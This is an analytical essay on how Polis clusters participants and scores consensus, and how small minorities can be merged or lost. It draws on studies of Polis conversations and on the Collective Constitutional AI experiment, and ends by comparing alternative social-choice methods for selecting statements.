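Next, principal component analysis reduces the table to two dimensions. In the Uber data, these captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes, so nearly 72% never reached the clustering step. Much of that was probably noise, but discarding it would also have hidden a small group that differed only on some third issue.

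The software then tries to undo the pull towards the middle by multiplying each person's distance from the centre of the map by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements that person voted on. Suppose two people have identical opinions on 200 statements, but one votes on all of them and the other on a random 50. Before the correction, the second person is only about a quarter as far from the centre as the first, and the correction doubles that to about a half. People with the same outlook can therefore end up spread along a line instead of close together. Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc".

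Finally, the software applies k-means to the map. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the next one. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, reports that the source code allows at most two groups in conversations with fewer than 12 participants. The maximum rises to five at 36 participants and goes no higher. The largest conversation in the study, run by the German political movement Aufstehen, had more than 33,000 participants, so five equal groups would have had over 6,600 members each. With so few groups, k-means will often split the majority before it separates a small group.

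The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, acknowledges this weakness. Its *Opinion Groups* describes k-means as "very limited in the kinds of patterns it can find", but defends it as predictable and easy to interpret.

A minority can also be at a disadvantage before any clustering, because Polis shows popular statements more often. It chooses the next statement with probability proportional to a priority score, and one factor in that score is the square of (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2). Suppose two statements have 30 votes each and separate people equally well. If 27 people agreed with one and 3 with the other, Polis is 49 times as likely to show the popular one next. New statements get a temporary boost, so an unpopular one still collects its first few votes. Gelauff reports that the order was purely random until January 2018 and, because of a software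 bug, roughly random again from March 2025 to July 2026.

### Group counts in 119 conversations

Gelauff collected 6.9 million votes from Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each, and compared the number of groups Polis reported with the number recalculated from the final votes.

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed from the final votes (112 conversations) |
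|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

Polis's group count matched the fresh calculation in 70 of 112 conversations. The fresh calculation found more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. Gelauff does not treat either count as correct, and the extra groups could be minorities that Polis had merged or subdivisions of a majority. Twelve conversations reached the cap of five groups, so six or seven might have fitted them better. Polis also never looks for fewer than two groups, so it would divide even a population with no distinct opinion groups.

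The difference arises because Polis updates its groups while people are still voting. Each update starts from the previous one's map, group centres and number of groups, and a new number of groups has to come out best four times in a row before the software adopts it. A grouping that suited the first few hundred voters can therefore influence the final one. The downloadable data contain only the end state, without the intermediate steps or their timing, and Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from them. Random starting points did not cause the mismatch, since six different ones gave identical results in 97.8% of cases.

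This makes it hard for members of a minority to challenge the result. They can cluster the final votes again, as Gelauff advises organisers to do, but they cannot trace how the official groups formed.

Participants cast few votes each. In the 64 conversations where organisers kept admitting new statements, the median participant voted on 15% of those available. In 48 others, which offered fewer statements, the median was 93%. The number of votes per person was similar, at 27 and 33, because people tended to stop after about four minutes in both groups.

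If a conversation has 200 statements and each person votes on a random 30, any two people will have voted on only 4.5 of the same statements on average. How close together the software places them then depends on a few shared votes and many averages filled in for missing votes. A shorter list would give better evidence about each person but leave out more of the statements that participants write, including any that express an unusual view.

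Organisers rejected 45% of participants' statements in the conversations with many statements and 48% in those with few. Rejected statements that had already collected votes drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement than other statements in the same conversation. More passes accounted for most of the difference, and the increase in disagreement was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits organisers removing unclear or irrelevant statements better than suppressing dissent, although there is no voting evidence on statements they rejected before anyone voted.

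### A veto for small groups

The best argument for Polis is the way it looks for common ground. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines a score that multiplies support across groups instead of adding up votes. For each group, the software calculates

(agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2),

which estimates the chance that a member agrees, and then multiplies the results together. A group of 100 affects the product as much as a group of 900.

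Suppose 900 people want a chatbot to leave religion out of condolence messages, 100 want it included, and all of them vote on three statements. The table compares the scores if Polis finds these two groups with the scores if it forms two groups of 500, one containing the whole minority and 400 members of the majority.

| Statement | Overall support | Score if the 100 are a group | Score if Polis splits the majority |
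|---|---|---|---|
| Leave religion out (only the 900 agree) | 90% | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ask first whether the person is religious (75% of each side agree) | 75% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Include religion (only the 100 agree) | 10% | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

When Polis puts the 100 minority voters in their own group, the compromise easily beats the majority's statement, which has 90% support. When Polis puts them in a larger group, the majority's statement wins, although nobody has changed their vote. They make up a fifth of that group, so they can only lower its support for the statement from 100% to 80%. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary a lot with the choice of groups.

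Even a minority that Polis recognises as a group can only keep statements off the consensus list. "Include religion" scores close to zero in both columns, so a list of high-scoring statements would not include it. Polis reports such views separately, listing the statements that members of each group are much more likely to support than everyone else. In the Uber consultation, these group lists contained the arguments for and against the company, while the consensus list included liability insurance for drivers, which both camps wanted. Training a reward model on the consensus list would lose the two camps' distinctive positions, which a developer could keep by using the group lists instead. Neither kind of list represents a minority that Polis has failed to recognise.

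Common ground can also be a poor guide to what people think. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, imagine 100 Republicans who all agree with one another and 100 Democrats who all agree with one another. One Republican and one Democrat also share a view that nobody else holds. A rule that ranks statements by their lowest support in any group, as Remesh's does in their account, would put this view first, because it has 1% support in each party while every other view has no support in one of them.

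### A constitution from 1,002 people

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used the multiplied score to choose principles for a language model. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 US adults representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, so a value position more common among those people would have been under-represented from the start.

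Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers removed duplicates and nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. Each person voted on roughly one in eight of these.

Polis sorted participants into two groups. A chart in the paper shows 708 members in one and 386 in the other, 92 more in total than the stated sample. On either total, the smaller group contained about a third of participants, so the people who held any position shared by only 5% or 10% were all in one of the two groups or spread across both.

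The researchers ranked the statements by their multiplied score and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was already using for Claude. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, slightly above the median of 0.70. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles, such as choosing the response that is "most fair and impartial".

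With two groups and this cut-off, a statement could qualify despite opposition from a fairly large minority. If everyone else supported it, it would still have qualified with up to 106 opponents all in the smaller group, or up to 196 all in the larger one (10% and 18% of the people in the chart). If the opponents had formed their own group, the score would have fallen almost to zero.

The researchers left out statements that divided the two groups, including one that an AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights and another that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Omitting both meant that neither side outvoted the other, but the finished constitution gives no direct guidance on the conflict. Huang and colleagues say that they left such trade-offs to the model. The later draft from Grounded Constitutional AI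 also avoided questions that divide the population.

Huang and colleagues conclude that participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave. They measure polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agree and disagree, so an even split scores 1 and a unanimous vote scores 0. The median statement scored 0.25, which means one person in eight dissented if nobody passed. The median can't show whether the dissenters are largely the same people on each statement, and so whether they form a stable minority. The researchers published the anonymised votes, so others could check, but each person cast so few votes that the answer might not be clear.

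Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well on language and maths. But on a test of political opinions, its answers matched those of every group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model's did. They attribute this to more frequent refusals to give an opinion. The model trained on points of agreement didn't represent the opposing sides any better, though many users may prefer a chatbot that stays out of politics. A developer who wanted several reward models would have had to start from the statements this exercise discarded.

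### Alternatives to the Polis summary

Researchers can't tell from past conversations how often Polis overlooks a minority, because nobody has an independent record of which groups existed. The data don't record what people thought of statements they never voted on, which statements the software showed them, or when organisers removed a statement. If a small group has no visible cluster, its members may have been absent, left early, or voted on too few of the statements that set them apart.

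Differences between conversations are also hard to interpret because organisers choose the topic, the participants and the rules together. Gelauff found the data by searching for public conversations, and 22 of the 119 came from a single Slovak organisation. The bug that made the statement order roughly random may allow a better comparison, because it changed one feature of the software independently of the organisers' choices. Gelauff proposes using the bug as a natural experiment but has not yet done so.

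A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) compared three ways of reducing a discussion to a few comments, using a nationally representative sample. One was Polis's clustering. Another drew on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, and was designed to cover all perspectives. The third was designed to avoid contradictions within each perspective. Participants consistently felt that the social-choice summary represented their concerns better than Polis's did. This is the most direct evidence that clustering leaves people less well represented. But the result is for participants as a whole, so small groups may have gained more than others from the social-choice summary, or nothing.

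Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes two social-choice methods for selecting statements. The first maximises the number of people who support at least one selected statement. The second aims at proportional representation. It gives a person who supports ℓ of the selected statements a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/ℓ and maximises the total score. Each additional statement a person supports adds less to the total, so the method favours statements backed by people who support few of the others selected.

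Neither method would necessarily have put a minority's view into a list as long as the public constitution. Suppose 900 people support all 75 statements on a list, including one that the other 100 oppose. Replacing that statement with one that only the 100 support would take 1/75 of a point from each of the 900, or 12 points in total. The 100 would gain more than that only if they supported seven or fewer of the other 74 statements. Most people want a chatbot to be honest and polite, so a religious minority would probably support dozens of the statements. Under both methods, it would then count as well represented even though the list left out the one view that sets it apart. Selecting statements separately for each contested issue would avoid this.

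Grossi also objects to each step of Polis's grouping. Filling in missing votes with averages attributes opinions to people who never expressed them, and principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no votes. K-means can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own position. Grossi instead proposes fair clustering, citing Kellerhals and Peters, and a fair way of reducing votes to two dimensions. These are research problems rather than a tested replacement, but Grossi is right to pair them, because fair clustering can't restore information lost in the reduction to two dimensions.

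Polis would also have to allow more than five groups, because with five, the 100 people in the condolence example would still be too few to meet the core's quota. They would need ten groups and a map on which their votes about religion still set them apart.
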